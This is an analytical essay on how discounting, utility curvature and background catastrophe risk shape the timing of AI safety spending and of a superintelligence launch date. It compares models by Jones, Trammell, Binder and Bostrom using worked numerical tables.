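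Jones finds this kind of conclusion unappealing and prefers values above 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner choose 1.5, based partly on other economic studies, including one that estimates γ from how people respond to wages. The two sets of evidence conflict because one number has to describe both how people value extra consumption and how the value of life rises with income. Neither was measured at consumption levels close to those an AI boom might bring, so a modeller should report results for several values of γ.

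### Is extinction just many deaths?

In these models, a 10% chance that everyone dies is as bad as the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse, which would support more caution.

If anything, governments seem to value preventing extinction less. In *Existential AI risk*, Chevalier (2025) looks at American spending on asteroid defence, which also protects against disasters that could kill whole populations. About $3 billion may have reduced the ten-year risk to Americans by 12 in a million. That implies about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones's model would suggest. Chevalier doesn't conclude that people care less about extinction, because voters may struggle to judge tiny probabilities and each country has an incentive to let others pay. Both problems could be worse for AI, because the probabilities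 are more disputed and holding back on AI costs countries money.

The acceptable risk of extinction also depends on how welfare counts population size. Jones gives an example in which the same number of people are born each year and AI doubles their lifespans, so the population doubles too. A planner who adds up everyone's well-being would accept up to a 50% risk of extinction to achieve this. A planner who cares about average well-being at each moment would accept no risk, because nobody is better off in any given year. The modeller chooses between these planners by deciding whether to multiply u(c) by the number of people alive in the formula for W.

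### People who don't exist yet

Jones's figure of 15.8% of GDP is calculated with no weight on future generations. Including one future generation the size of the present population raises it to 29.5%. Giving more weight to the future also makes society less willing to accept risk in exchange for a singularity. With γ at 2, lowering the discount rate (net of births) from 1% to −0.45% cuts the highest acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%.

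If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%. With a fixed birth rate, fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever, and a patient planner weights that growth heavily. This result is a poor guide to policy, since a planner who cares this much about future people could also try to increase births or wait for safer AI.

Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that democratic governments should not base their catastrophe policy on the value of all future generations, because doing so would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today. They think standard cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes than governments do. Jones's selfish calculation reaches a similar conclusion, though only for risks that money can reduce.

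## Pure time preference

Pure time preference is one of several reasons a planner might give the future less weight. A planner with pure time preference values a benefit less simply because it comes later, even if it is just as large, just as certain and goes to equally well-off people. Each year of delay multiplies the benefit's value by e^(−ρ), where ρ is the annual rate of pure time preference. At a ρ of 1.5%, a safe transition 30 years from now counts 64% as much as one today (e^(−0.015 × 30) ≈ 0.64).

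The rate of pure time preference applies to well-being, which people don't discount in the same way as money. Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, pointed out that anyone who can borrow and lend at an interest rate r must be equally pleased with £1 now and £(1 + r) next year, so their discount rate for money is r. Their discount rate for well-being can be different, because an extra pound adds less to their well-being in years when they spend more.

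### What does not belong in ρ

Background risk (δ) is the easiest thing to confuse with ρ, because the two have the same effect on a schedule when the funder can't change the risk. But evidence can show that an estimate of δ is wrong, while ρ is a value judgement. Parfit's *Energy Policy and the Further Future* gives the example of radiation that might leak in 400 years. At a 5% discount rate, one death next year counts for as much as about 280 million deaths in 400 years. (Parfit's own figure, over a billion, is too high.) People might think the later leak much less likely to kill anyone, because someone will have found a remedy. That would be a reason to expect fewer deaths, but not to care less about those that occur.

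Published discount rates often combine pure time preference with risk. Dietz and Matei (2015), in *Spaces for agreement*, list the rates at which climate economists have discounted well-being: 0% for William Cline, 0.1% for Nicholas Stern and 3% for William Nordhaus's early work. Stern's 0.1% is the extinction risk mentioned earlier, so his ρ in the strict sense is zero. Most of Cook and Corlouer's 2% is also background risk. *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk* defends a positive rate because something outside the model may make its predictions wrong, which is also a claim about probability.

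Growing wealth is a reason to discount money. In the standard formula, the discount rate for money is ρ + γG, where G is the growth rate of consumption and γ is the curvature of utility. *Discounting disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) surveyed experts on the overall rate and its parts. The median overall rate was 2%, but the median ρ was only 0.5%. A safety funder who used the first figure as ρ would count success in 30 years as worth 55% as much as success today, instead of 86%. This would count the effects of wealth twice, because they already enter a scheduling model through the value at stake and the cost of giving up consumption.

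Models should represent research going out of date as decay in the knowledge stock, not as a higher ρ. In the earlier worked example, a decay rate of 3% a year left the best schedule unchanged, whereas adding 3 percentage points to ρ would raise the best share of the fund to spend each year from 3.3% to 7.6%.

Other people may also solve the problem first. If the chance that they haven't done so falls by 2% a year, a funder's later research loses value just as it would with a ρ of 2%. But the funder can spend its remaining money on something else once the problem is solved, which it couldn't do after extinction.

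Other people's partial progress can even favour waiting, which no positive discount rate could represent. In the example where a funder can buy 20 units of research now or 40 units just before year 25, suppose 60 units are needed for an even chance of success. If others supply 20 units by year 25, the chance of success from waiting rises from about 1% to 25%, while the chance from spending now stays below 1%.

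### Should ρ be zero?

Ramsey wrote that discounting later enjoyments is "ethically indefensible and arises merely from the weakness of the imagination". Parfit compares time with distance. We often owe more to people who live near us, but nobody concludes that the effects of our actions matter less by some percentage with each yard of distance.

One of the main objections to setting ρ at zero comes from Ramsey's own calculation. He found that a family with an income of £500 a year should then save about £300 of it, which he admitted was far more than anyone would normally suggest. If later benefits count in full, a small gain that lasts forever can justify almost any sacrifice now.

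Parfit replies that morality may limit how much one generation has to give up, and that we should state this limit directly. Suppose we can prevent either a minor catastrophe soon or a major one later, and each would require the same sacrifice from us. A discount rate could lead us to prevent the minor one, even though we would sacrifice just as much. A funder scheduling a fixed budget is in the same position, since it has already decided how much to give up. The objection from excessive sacrifice is therefore a reason to limit the budget, not to use a positive ρ when scheduling it.

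Nordhaus, the best-known critic of near-zero rates, argues in *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change* (2006) that Stern's call for immediate deep cuts in emissions depends on such a rate. The Cato Institute's *Nordhaus vs Stern* quotes his example of a "wrinkle" in the climate that will cost the world 0.01% of its output every year from 2200 onwards. Nordhaus calculates that Stern's method would justify paying 15% of a year's world consumption today to remove the wrinkle, and calls this absurd. A simpler calculation with logarithmic utility gives about 8% at a ρ of 0.1%, and 0.04% at a ρ of 1.5%. Nearly all the value at the low rate comes from adding up damage over many centuries. Few people would trust a forecast that far ahead, so some of the absurdity may come from assuming that we could know about the wrinkle.

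Nordhaus prefers to infer the rate from market returns, which show how people actually trade the present against the future. Ramsey gives a reason to doubt this method. While a country is still building up its capital, the interest rate depends mainly on what borrowers can earn with it, and can be much higher than the rate needed to persuade savers to wait. Parfit adds that even if most people care less about the future, this doesn't show that they are right to.

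Another defence appeals to special relationships. Most people think they may favour their own children over strangers, and perhaps their grandchildren to a lesser degree. Parfit objects that such a preference should level off, since nobody cares more about the fifteenth generation than the sixteenth, and that it doesn't permit us to seriously harm those we favour less. Mogensen, in *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, answers these objections but finds other limits to the argument. The argument would justify a discount based on who benefits, like Ben's, which allows for deaths among people alive today.

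### The spread of expert opinion

Drupp and colleagues surveyed academics who had published on social discounting, and 180 of them recommended a value for ρ. Zero was the most common answer, and 38% of respondents chose a rate between 0% and 0.1%. The table shows the worked example under the range of answers and under Nordhaus's early rate, with no other discounting.

| ρ | Source | Value of success in 30 years, relative to today | Share of fund to spend per year |
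|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Most common answer | 100% | 3.3% |
| 0.5% | Median answer | 86% | 4.0% |
| 1.1% | Mean answer | 72% | 4.9% |
| 3% | Nordhaus's early work | 41% | 7.6% |
| 8% | Highest answer | 9% | 14.7% |

The survey asked about public projects with effects more than a century away, and called ρ the "rate of societal pure time preference (or utility discount rate)". Some respondents may have taken "utility discount rate" to include extinction risk. The respondents were also people who study discounting, mostly economists, and philosophers tend to favour a rate of zero more strongly.

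Differences within the middle of this range can change a decision. In the opening two-date case, Ana slightly preferred to invest and spend late, but she would do better to spend early if her ρ were above 0.74% a year. She would therefore wait at the experts' median rate but spend early at their mean rate.

Dietz and Matei look for choices that don't depend on the exact rate. If one option has produced at least as much benefit as another by every date, and more by some date, anyone who prefers benefits sooner should choose it. When applied to climate policy, a looser version of this test found that everyone except people with extreme preferences about time and risk should favour large emissions cuts. Neither of Ana's plans passes the strict test. When points are weighted by the odds of arrival, early spending leads 5 to 1 in year 10, but late spending leads 8 to 7 in year 40.

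### Spending sooner and spending less

As long as a funder can't affect when AI arrives, a higher rate of pure time preference (ρ) makes the funder spend a fixed budget faster. If the funder can also decide how much to devote to AI safety, a higher ρ makes safety less attractive overall, as in the growth models, because most of the benefit of a safe transition comes after the transition.

Suppose that a foundation sets aside some money for AI safety and spends the rest now on malaria nets, where each dollar does the same amount of good straight away. A safe transition brings a constant flow of well-being, v, forever, so its value when it happens is v/ρ. The other assumptions are those of the worked example. If a foundation with a ρ of 1% sets aside $100 million, one with a ρ of 2% should do as follows:

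| | ρ = 1% | ρ = 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Money set aside for AI safety | $100m | $23m |
| Share spent per year | 4.7% | 6.1% |
| Spending now | $4.7m | $1.4m |

Doubling the rate of pure time preference, ρ, halves the value of a safe transition, and discounting over the wait for AI reduces what remains by a seventh. A unit of research is then worth 43% as much, so the foundation moves money from safety to malaria until the last dollar spent on each does equal good. The less patient foundation spends its safety money faster, but it has moved so much to malaria that it spends 70% less on safety today. If both foundations had to spend $100 million on safety, the less patient one would spend $6.1 million today and the more patient one $4.7 million.

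The cut would be smaller if the other grants also paid off over many decades, because a higher ρ would reduce their value too. The effect on timing can reverse if the decision-maker chooses when to launch AI.

### Patient funders among impatient ones

Most money belongs to people who discount the future, and Philip Trammell argues that this gives patient funders a reason to save. In *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’...* (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020), he supposes that investments return 6% a year while the cost of improving someone's life rises 4% a year as people get richer. Ordinary investors accept this 2% gap because they discount their own later well-being by 2% a year. A funder with a ρ of zero can do about 2% more good for each year it waits, or about 1.8 times as much after 30 years. Similarly, a hundred-year lease costs about 90% of the price of owning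 land outright, so a patient buyer can get all use of the land after the first century for the remaining 10%.

If impact rises with the logarithm of yearly spending and the present is a typical time, Trammell's rule is that even a perfectly patient funder should spend a share of its assets each year equal to the yearly chance of losing their value, through extinction, expropriation or trustees who abandon the fund's purpose. If these risks add up to 1%, the funder should spend 1% a year. Money for AI safety is also useless once AI arrives, so the yearly chance of its arrival has to be added. If that chance is 5%, the funder should spend 6% a year. Trammell agrees that people who expect transformative AI within a decade or so should spend a lot now.

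Other funders complicate this. In Trammell (2021), *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, several funders with different rates of pure time preference pay for the same public good. In the simplest cases, only the impatient funders spend at first, and only the patient ones spend later.

For example, consider a case with two periods in which money earns no return and the benefit in each period is the logarithm of total spending in that period. An impatient funder has $60 million and a patient funder has $40 million. The impatient funder gives the later period a third of the weight of the earlier one, so it wants $75 million of the combined $100 million spent early and $25 million spent late. The patient funder wants an even split. If the patient funder spends $20 million in each period, the impatient one spends $55 million early and $5 million late, and gets exactly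 the split it wants. The patient funder can get closest to an even split by saving all its money for the later period, in which case the impatient one spends everything early and the split is 60 to 40.

The impatient have what Trammell calls a "first-mover advantage", because they can spend their money early and leave the patient to pay for later years. In the long run, though, the patient gain the advantage by saving. Ramsey had already described an extreme version of this, in which families with different discount rates end up in two classes, with the thrifty having all they could want and the "improvident" living at subsistence level.

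For AI safety, funders who expect AI soon behave like impatient ones, since the arrival hazard and ρ have the same effect on spending. A funder who expects AI late may therefore do best to save and let those who expect it soon pay for urgent work. But the public good in Trammell's model lasts only as long as someone keeps paying for it, whereas research done for an early arrival can still help if AI comes late. Patient funders therefore have more reason to contribute early than the model implies.

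### When the rate is not constant

Ramsey argued that ρ must be the same at every distance in time for successive generations with the same preferences to agree. Suppose people discount the next fifty years at a high rate and everything after that at a low one. People in 1928 would compare benefits in 2000 and 2050 using the low rate, but people in 2000 would use the high rate and might reverse the decision.

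The same thing can happen to one planner within a few years. Imagine a safety team that gives full weight to the current year and half weight to every later year. It is considering a training programme that costs 10 units of well-being in the year it starts. The benefits all come in later years. They total 30 units if the programme starts in year 0, and 4 units less for each year of delay, because there will be less time to use the training before AI arrives. The table shows the value of each starting date, as the team judges it in different years:

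| Start in | Judged in year 0 | Judged in year 1 | Judged in year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | 5 | | |
| Year 1 | 8 | 3 | |
| Year 2 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Year 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

In year 0 the team plans to start in year 1. When year 1 comes, the cost is immediate and counts in full, so the team now prefers year 2, and in year 2 it prefers year 3. By year 4, even starting the following year is worth nothing to the team, and it gives up on a programme that would have been worth 20 units at full weight if started immediately. With a constant rate, the team would rank years 1 and 2 the same way in year 0 as in year 1.

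Plans become inconsistent when the discount rate depends on how far a year is from the present, but not when the rate changes on a fixed calendar date. For example, if everyone expects background risk to fall from 2% to 0.1% in 2050, planners in 2030 and 2040 will discount the years after 2050 in the same way.

A group can have inconsistent preferences even if none of its members do. Suppose half of a foundation's trustees have a ρ of zero and half have a ρ of 3%, and the board averages their weights for each future date. The board discounts the coming year at 1.5%, but a year six decades away at only about 0.4%, because by then the impatient trustees' weights are too small to affect the average much. When that year arrives, a board with the same mix of views will discount it at 1.5%. Trustees who foresee this could commit money to a fixed schedule of grants, but would then be less able to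 respond to news about when AI will arrive.

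## Other catastrophes that could come first

Suppose a pandemic destroys civilisation in 2040, five years before AI would have arrived. The safety research done by then and any money still in the fund achieve nothing. The date weight accounts for this through the survival probability S(t), which falls faster when the background risk δ is higher.

### Why background risk favours early work

Late arrival dates lose more weight than early ones, because there is more time for something else to go wrong first. In the two-date case, a background risk of 2% a year leaves an 82% chance of reaching year 10 and a 45% chance of reaching year 40. Early spending then adds 5.0 percentage points to the chance of a safe transition and late spending adds 4.0, so Ana should spend early. At 0.1% a year, late spending is better, adding 7.7 points compared with 6.9 for early spending. Early spending becomes the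 better choice when the background risk rises above 0.74% a year, the same threshold as for pure time preference.

This happens only because the arrival date is uncertain. If everyone knew that AI would arrive in year 40, background risk would multiply the value of every schedule by the same number, so the best schedule would stay the same. A pandemic in year 30 would waste the research whether it was finished in year 5 or year 25.

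Some disasters, such as a government seizing the money or a war wiping out the investments, would destroy the fund but leave the research intact. In the worked example with a linear success function, a yearly chance of losing the whole fund speeds up spending exactly as much as an equal chance of extinction, because unspent money does no good in either case. Finished research keeps its value if only the fund is lost, but this raises the value of every schedule in the same proportion, so the best schedule doesn't change.

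### Is 2% a year too high?

Cook and Corlouer intend their 2% discount rate to cover existential risks other than AI, lesser catastrophes that would make AI safety work useless, and unknown dangers that could strike in any year. At that rate, a safe transition in 2100 is worth 21% as much as one in 2022, when they wrote. If the whole 2% is the annual risk of such catastrophes, there is a 79% chance that at least one makes the work useless by 2100.

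They also ran their model at 0.5% and 5%, the ends of their 90% confidence interval. Present spending rose with the rate, as it does in the worked example (from 4.0% of the fund a year to 10.4%).

A commenter on the EA Forum objected that 2% seemed far too high for existential risk from sources other than AI. Published estimates support the objection. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, by Hadshar with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports the results of a 2022 tournament in which 169 superforecasters and experts estimated such risks. The tournament defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of people within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population below 5,000. The median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. These totals include AI, so the table shows them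 with each group's estimate for AI subtracted.

It does the same for Ord's 2020 estimates, which are 1 in 6 for total existential risk over a century and 1 in 10 for the risk from AI. The lowest figure is a 2015 estimate by Pamlin and Armstrong, cited in *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate*. The last column applies each rate to the worked example.

| Estimate, excluding AI | Total risk | Risk per year | Share of fund to spend per year |
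|---|---|---|---|
| Pamlin and Armstrong, extinction | 0.13% in a century | 0.001% | 3.3% |
| Superforecasters, extinction | 0.6% by 2100 | 0.008% | 3.3% |
| Experts, extinction | 3% by 2100 | 0.04% | 3.3% |
| Ord, existential catastrophe | 7% in a century | 0.08% | 3.4% |
| Superforecasters, catastrophe | 7% by 2100 | 0.09% | 3.4% |
| Experts, catastrophe | 9% by 2100 | 0.12% | 3.5% |
| Cook and Corlouer's discount rate | 79% by 2100 | 2% | 6.1% |

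The tournament figures are rough. Medians from separate questions don't combine exactly, and the experts' figure for AI comes only from AI specialists. The superforecasters' separate estimates for nuclear, biological and natural extinction add up to only 0.09%, so most of their 0.6% has no named cause. But errors of this size hardly change the schedule. The highest estimate is about a hundred times the lowest, yet moving from the lowest to the highest raises the share to spend each year only from 3.3% to 3.5%. In *Giving now vs. later for existential risk*, Dickens (2020) concluded from several simple models that the probability of extinction has relatively little effect on when to give.

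The true risk may be higher than the tournament suggests, because its forecasts are four years old and AI tools may since have made it easier to engineer a pandemic. Nobody can yet check its forecasts for 2100. The tournament rewarded long-range answers by how well forecasters predicted each other's answers, and there is little evidence that people who do this well are also accurate about the distant future. But even at ten times the tournament's rate, the risk of catastrophe would be only about 1% a year.

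Cook and Corlouer's rate also covers more than existential risk. *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* quotes a very tentative estimate by Trammell that institutions designed to last lose their money or their purpose at about 0.5% a year. Adding 0.1% for catastrophes gives 0.6%, which implies spending 4.1% of the fund each year. The 0.5% run therefore looks like a better guide than the standard one, unless a funder also wants to allow for other people solving the problem first. All nine of Cook and Corlouer's main cases use 2%, which probably makes their recommended spending rates somewhat too high.

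The choice matters less to a funder who expects AI soon. With a median arrival date four years away, the worked example gives a spending rate of 24% a year if the background risk is 2%, and 21% if it is 0.1%.

### Counting the same catastrophe twice

Some forecasts of when AI will arrive are conditional on no catastrophe coming first, and a modeller has to multiply these by S(t). Other forecasts already allow for catastrophes. Someone who thinks a nuclear war might come first, for example, will have lowered the probability of late dates, so multiplying by S(t) would count the war twice. Cotton-Barratt uses the second kind of forecast. The appendix defines the probability of facing a risk as an absolute probability, not one conditional on civilisation surviving until then.

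The mistake can change a decision. Suppose the background risk is 0.5% a year and, if no catastrophe intervenes, AI is equally likely to arrive in year 10 or year 40. The survival probabilities are 95% and 82%, so the absolute chances of arrival are 47.6% and 40.9%, with an 11.5% chance that a catastrophe comes first. A modeller who takes these absolute chances from a forecaster and multiplies them by survival again gets the second row:

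| Calculation | Weight of year 10 | Weight of year 40 | Points from spending early | Points from spending late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival counted once | 0.476 | 0.409 | 6.4 | 6.7 |
| Survival counted twice | 0.452 | 0.335 | 5.9 | 5.6 |

Ana should wait, but she would spend early if she followed the second calculation, which has the same effect as doubling the background risk to 1% a year.

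A modeller can also include AI risk in δ by mistake. *The discount rate is not zero* describes Ord's proposal to discount only by the "catastrophe rate", which combines all natural and human-caused risks, including AI. In a scheduling model, the chance that AI causes the catastrophe belongs in the success function, so δ should exclude it. With Ord's numbers, excluding AI lowers the yearly rate from 0.18% to 0.08%.

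AI's arrival might also make money worthless, either because everyone is dead or because everyone has all they need. *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* puts the yearly chance of this between 0.1% and about 3%, and includes it in a funder's discount rate. Including it makes sense for a fund with no other model of AI, but here the arrival density p(t) already accounts for it, so adding it to d would count it twice.

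### When the danger changes over time

A constant δ suits some dangers better than others. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) distinguishes state risks, which build up for as long as the world stays vulnerable, from step risks, which come from a single event such as the creation of a new technology. Asteroids and nuclear war are state risks. By Ord's estimates, state risks total only about 0.3% per century. Much of the remaining non-AI risk comes from engineered pandemics, which could become easier to cause as biotechnology improves.

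Changes in the risk affect present spending in a surprising way. The table again uses the worked example, but lets the background risk change after ten years:

| Risk per year, first ten years | Risk per year, afterwards | Share of fund to spend per year, at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 3.4% |
| 2% | 0.1% | 3.6% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 5.8% |
| 2% | 2% | 6.1% |

A danger that lasts only for the next decade makes little difference, because it cuts the weight of every later arrival date by the same proportion and so doesn't change how those dates compare with each other. A danger that starts in ten years and then persists makes almost as much difference as one that is always there. It cuts the weight of year 40 much more than that of year 15, which makes saving for late arrivals less attractive.

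*Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* reaches a similar result for a general charitable fund. The fund should spend less as its discount rate falls, but in one example the best spending rate drops only from 0.11% a year at the start to 0.10% in the long run. The essay notes that another reasonable model gives a much larger difference.

Without AI, the superforecasters' estimates imply a yearly risk of catastrophe of about 0.1% until 2050 and slightly less afterwards.

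Some dangers may depend on how close AI is rather than on the date. Rival countries might go to war to stop each other from building it, or a system just short of the threshold might help someone design a pathogen. Suppose these dangers add a 3% risk of catastrophe in each of the last five years before AI arrives. Every arrival date then loses the same 14% of its weight, so the schedule doesn't change. The funder should move work earlier if the run-up would be longer or more dangerous for late arrivals, and later if it would be longer or more dangerous for early ones, perhaps because sudden progress would alarm rivals more.

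### How risks interact

Humanity gets through safely only if it avoids the other catastrophes and the AI transition also goes well, so the overall chance is the product S × Q. Suppose the risk from AI is 40% and the risk from everything else is 20%. The chance of getting through is 0.6 × 0.8, or 48%. Halving the risk from AI raises it to 64%, a gain of 16 points. If someone has already halved the other risks to 10%, the same work on AI raises it from 54% to 72%, a gain of 18 points. Pandemic prevention and AI safety therefore each make the other more valuable.

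The opposite can be true of catastrophes that leave survivors poorer. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) measures the benefit of preventing a catastrophe as the largest share of present and future consumption that society would give up to prevent it. In the paper's simplest example, two catastrophes are certain to happen later unless society prevents them, and each would halve consumption. The curvature of utility, γ, is 2. Society would give up 33% of its consumption to prevent one of them if the other didn't exist, but 40% if it did. The second catastrophe makes people poorer, so each remaining unit of consumption matters more to them. This effect is large enough to raise the share society would give up only if γ is above 1.

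Society would give up 60% to prevent both, which is less than twice 40%, because the first sacrifice makes the second more painful. If preventing each catastrophe costs 35% of consumption, each project passes a cost-benefit test on its own, yet society does best by preventing just one:

| Catastrophes prevented | Welfare |
|---|---|
| Neither | −5.00 |
| One | −4.62 |
| Both | −4.73 |

Dealing with the worst catastrophe first can also be a mistake. In another of Martin and Pindyck's examples, the first of three catastrophes would be the best choice if society could prevent only one. Preventing all three would be better than preventing the first alone, but the best plan is to prevent only the second and third.

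They also apply the method to seven real dangers, using numbers they call speculative. With γ at 2, society should prevent all of them except a climate catastrophe and earthquakes. With γ at 4, it should prevent a climate catastrophe but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes. In both cases, the benefit of preventing each danger, considered alone, exceeds the cost.

These results matter for governments considering safety budgets as large as the 15.8% of GDP in Jones's baseline case. A country that spends that much on AI safety has less left for pandemics and should judge the two programmes together. A foundation's grants are too small to change how much a country's people value their remaining income, so it can ignore this effect, but it still has to account for the product S × Q, which applies to budgets of any size.

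### Catastrophes that civilisation recovers from

A nuclear war could kill most people and destroy most industry without ending humanity. The survivors' descendants would probably rebuild and eventually develop advanced AI. Some safety research might survive and be useful a century or two later, so a war that came before AI should not count as a total loss in S(t). But the funder's unspent money would almost certainly be gone. In the worked example, that loss alone speeds up spending as much as an equal risk of extinction would.

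The war could also come after a safe transition. If it destroyed the AI systems along with the industry that runs them, civilisation would have to go through the AI transition again. Let p be the risk of existential catastrophe in the first transition, q the chance of such a setback after a safe one, and p₂ the risk in the second transition. The total risk is

p + (1 − p) × q × p₂.

If p and p₂ are both 20% and q is 15%, the total is 22.4%. If setbacks can keep happening, with the same risks each time, it is

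p / (1 − (1 − p)q),

or 22.7%. In that case, cutting the chance of a setback by one percentage point reduces the total about a fifth as much as cutting the risk of each AI transition by one point.

The second transition might be less dangerous than the first. Suppose the 20% risk comes from not knowing how hard the problem is, with an 80% chance that the available methods always work and a 20% chance that they always fail. A civilisation that has survived the first transition then knows that the methods work, so p₂ is zero if it still has them. But if the 20% is a matter of luck, surviving the first transition is no evidence about the second.

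It is also unclear how much safety research would survive a long collapse. Most of it exists as digital files and in the memories of a few people, and both could be lost. But the most important ideas might fit in a printed book, and people who knew that an earlier civilisation had built advanced AI would have strong reasons to look for its records. Storing those ideas on paper in several places would be cheap and would let research done for the first transition help with the second.

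A possible second transition lowers the value of success in the first, by 3% in this example (q × p₂). If the reduction is the same for every arrival date, it doesn't change the schedule for safety research. But if AI arrives early, the world may have had less time to control nuclear weapons and engineered viruses, which would make a setback more likely and give later arrival dates more weight. Because of the risk of a setback, a fund could also do useful work after a safe transition, such as protecting against pandemics and wars. Money left over when AI arrives would then have some value, which is a reason to spend a little more slowly beforehand.

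## When the launch date is also a choice

In the models so far, nobody can choose when AI arrives. In practice, AI companies and governments have some influence over the date. A later launch gives researchers more time to make AI safe, but another catastrophe may strike first, and people go on dying of ordinary causes in the meantime. The objective must now be used to choose a launch date as well as a research schedule. Pure time preference (ρ) makes a funder with a fixed budget spend faster, but it can delay the launch when the date is also a choice.

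Suppose one decision-maker can launch a superintelligent AI at any time, and that safety research continues until then. If launching today carries a risk p₀ of killing everyone, and research lowers that risk at a constant rate r, the launch risk at date t is

P(t) = p₀ e^(−rt).

Here r is the rate at which launch risk falls, not the return on money. The success function Q is 1 − P. The test case below assumes, for illustration only, that launch risk is 50% today and falls by 10% a year, which makes r about 0.105.

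### The best chance for humanity

The simplest model of this choice, which Bostrom calls "minimalist", is Binder's from 2021. Binder maximises the probability that humanity reaches a good outcome, as Ana does. A safe launch secures the future, while an unsafe launch or an earlier catastrophe ends it. Launching at date t therefore succeeds with probability

e^(−δt) × Q(t),

where δ is the background risk. Waiting another year lowers the first factor by the proportion δ and raises the second. Humanity should launch when the proportional yearly gain in Q has fallen to δ. For example, if another year of research would raise the chance of a safe launch from 80% to 81%, the proportional gain is 1.25%, so waiting is worthwhile unless background risk is higher than that.

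When launch risk falls at a constant rate, the highest risk worth accepting is

P* = δ/(δ + r).

With δ at 0.1% a year, P* is 0.9%, and the risk takes about 38 years to fall to that level from 50%. The starting risk doesn't appear in the formula for P*, so a higher starting risk only lengthens the wait, to about 44 years if it is 99%.

However good the research is, it can justify only a limited delay. The chance of a safe launch can't exceed 100%, so waiting T years can beat launching today only if the chance of surviving those years exceeds today's chance of a safe launch. If a launch today has a 50% chance of being safe, T can't exceed 693 years when the annual background risk δ is 0.1%, or 35 years when δ is 2%. If background risk always stays above some positive level, humanity should eventually launch even if AI remains very dangerous, because some other catastrophe would be certain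 eventually if it never did.

The best launch date is much more sensitive to background risk than a funder's spending was. The superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk, 0.008% a year, implies waiting 62 years in the test case. The experts' estimate for catastrophes, 0.12%, implies 36 years, and Cook and Corlouer's 2% implies only 11. But getting the date wrong reduces humanity's chance of surviving by less than these differences suggest. If δ is 0.1%, launching after 20 years gives humanity a 92% chance of surviving, compared with 95% after 38 years.

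### The longest lives for people alive today

Bostrom's 2026 paper maximises the expected remaining life-years of people who already exist. It begins with a choice between launching now and never launching. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Superintelligence might cure ageing and keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching with a risk x of killing everyone then raises life expectancy if

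(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any risk below 97%. Bostrom compares this to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

In general, let m₀ be the yearly death rate before AI and m₁ the rate after a successful launch, and let q be how good a year of life after AI is compared with a year now. Launching is then better than never launching if

x < 1 − m₁/(q m₀).

Doubling the quality of life raises the threshold only from 97.1% to 98.6%. The assumed lifespan matters much more. If AI extended life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, the threshold would be 33% with no change in quality of life, or 67% if quality doubled.

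The 97% figure doesn't mean that people should launch at that risk if they can wait for a lower one. When the date is a choice, the highest risk worth accepting is

P* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

In the test case, that is 19%, which the launch risk reaches after 9.4 years. The objective and the death rates are the same as before, but the alternative to launching now is a safer launch later rather than no launch.

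If nobody died after a successful launch, m₁ would be zero and this formula would be Binder's, with each person's death rate in place of δ. The two models give such different dates mainly because a person's yearly chance of dying is 2.5%, 25 times the background risk assumed for humanity.

### Comparing the objectives

Bostrom also discounts future life-years by pure time preference and allows for a better life after AI. With both additions, the highest acceptable risk is

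P* = [m₀ + ρ − (m₁ + ρ)/q] / (m₀ + ρ + r).

The table applies the formulas to the test case. Its fourth and fifth columns use a background risk of 0.1% a year and a death rate of 2.5% a year in every row. The last column shows how fast a small safety funder should spend at the start if it knows the launch date. It uses the 9% return and the diminishing returns from the earlier worked example.

| Objective | Wait before launch | Launch risk | Chance that humanity comes through | Chance that a person alive today lives to see a safe launch | Share of fund to spend per year, at the start |
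|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binder | 38 years | 0.9% | 95% | 39% | 1.2% |
| Bostrom, no discounting | 9.4 years | 19% | 81% | 64% | 8.9% |
| Bostrom, ρ = 3% | 11.3 years | 15% | 84% | 64% | 7.0% |
| Bostrom, ρ = 3%, life after AI ten times as good | 4.1 years | 32% | 67% | 61% | 22% |

Binder's objective gives humanity the best chance of surviving, but most people alive today would die before the launch. Under Bostrom's undiscounted objective, the average person is much more likely to live to see a safe launch, but there is a one-in-five chance that humanity doesn't survive.

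These objectives affect the funder's spending only through the launch date. Once that date is certain, background risk and pure time preference no longer affect the best schedule. In every row, spending should rise by about 13% a year until the launch. A later launch means the fund has to last longer, so spending starts lower. In the earlier example, where nobody could influence the arrival date, adding a ρ of 3% more than doubled the share of the fund to spend each year. Here the same change lowers the starting share from 8.9% to 7.0%, because it delays the launch.

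How much the two objectives disagree also depends on how quickly research makes AI safer. The next table keeps the initial risk at 50% and uses Bostrom's objective without discounting:

| Yearly fall in launch risk | Wait, Binder | Wait, Bostrom |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3 months | None |
| 1% | 170 years | None |
| 10% | 38 years | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 8.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 3.1 years | 1.7 years |

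The best launch dates under the two objectives are furthest apart when progress is 1% a year. Waiting a year then lowers the launch risk by about half a percentage point, but 2.5% of the people alive today die during that year. Someone who counts only people alive today should therefore launch immediately, while someone who wants humanity to survive should wait 170 years, even though everyone alive today will have died by then. The gap is smaller when progress is very fast, because a long wait is unnecessary, and when it is very slow, because a long wait is useless.

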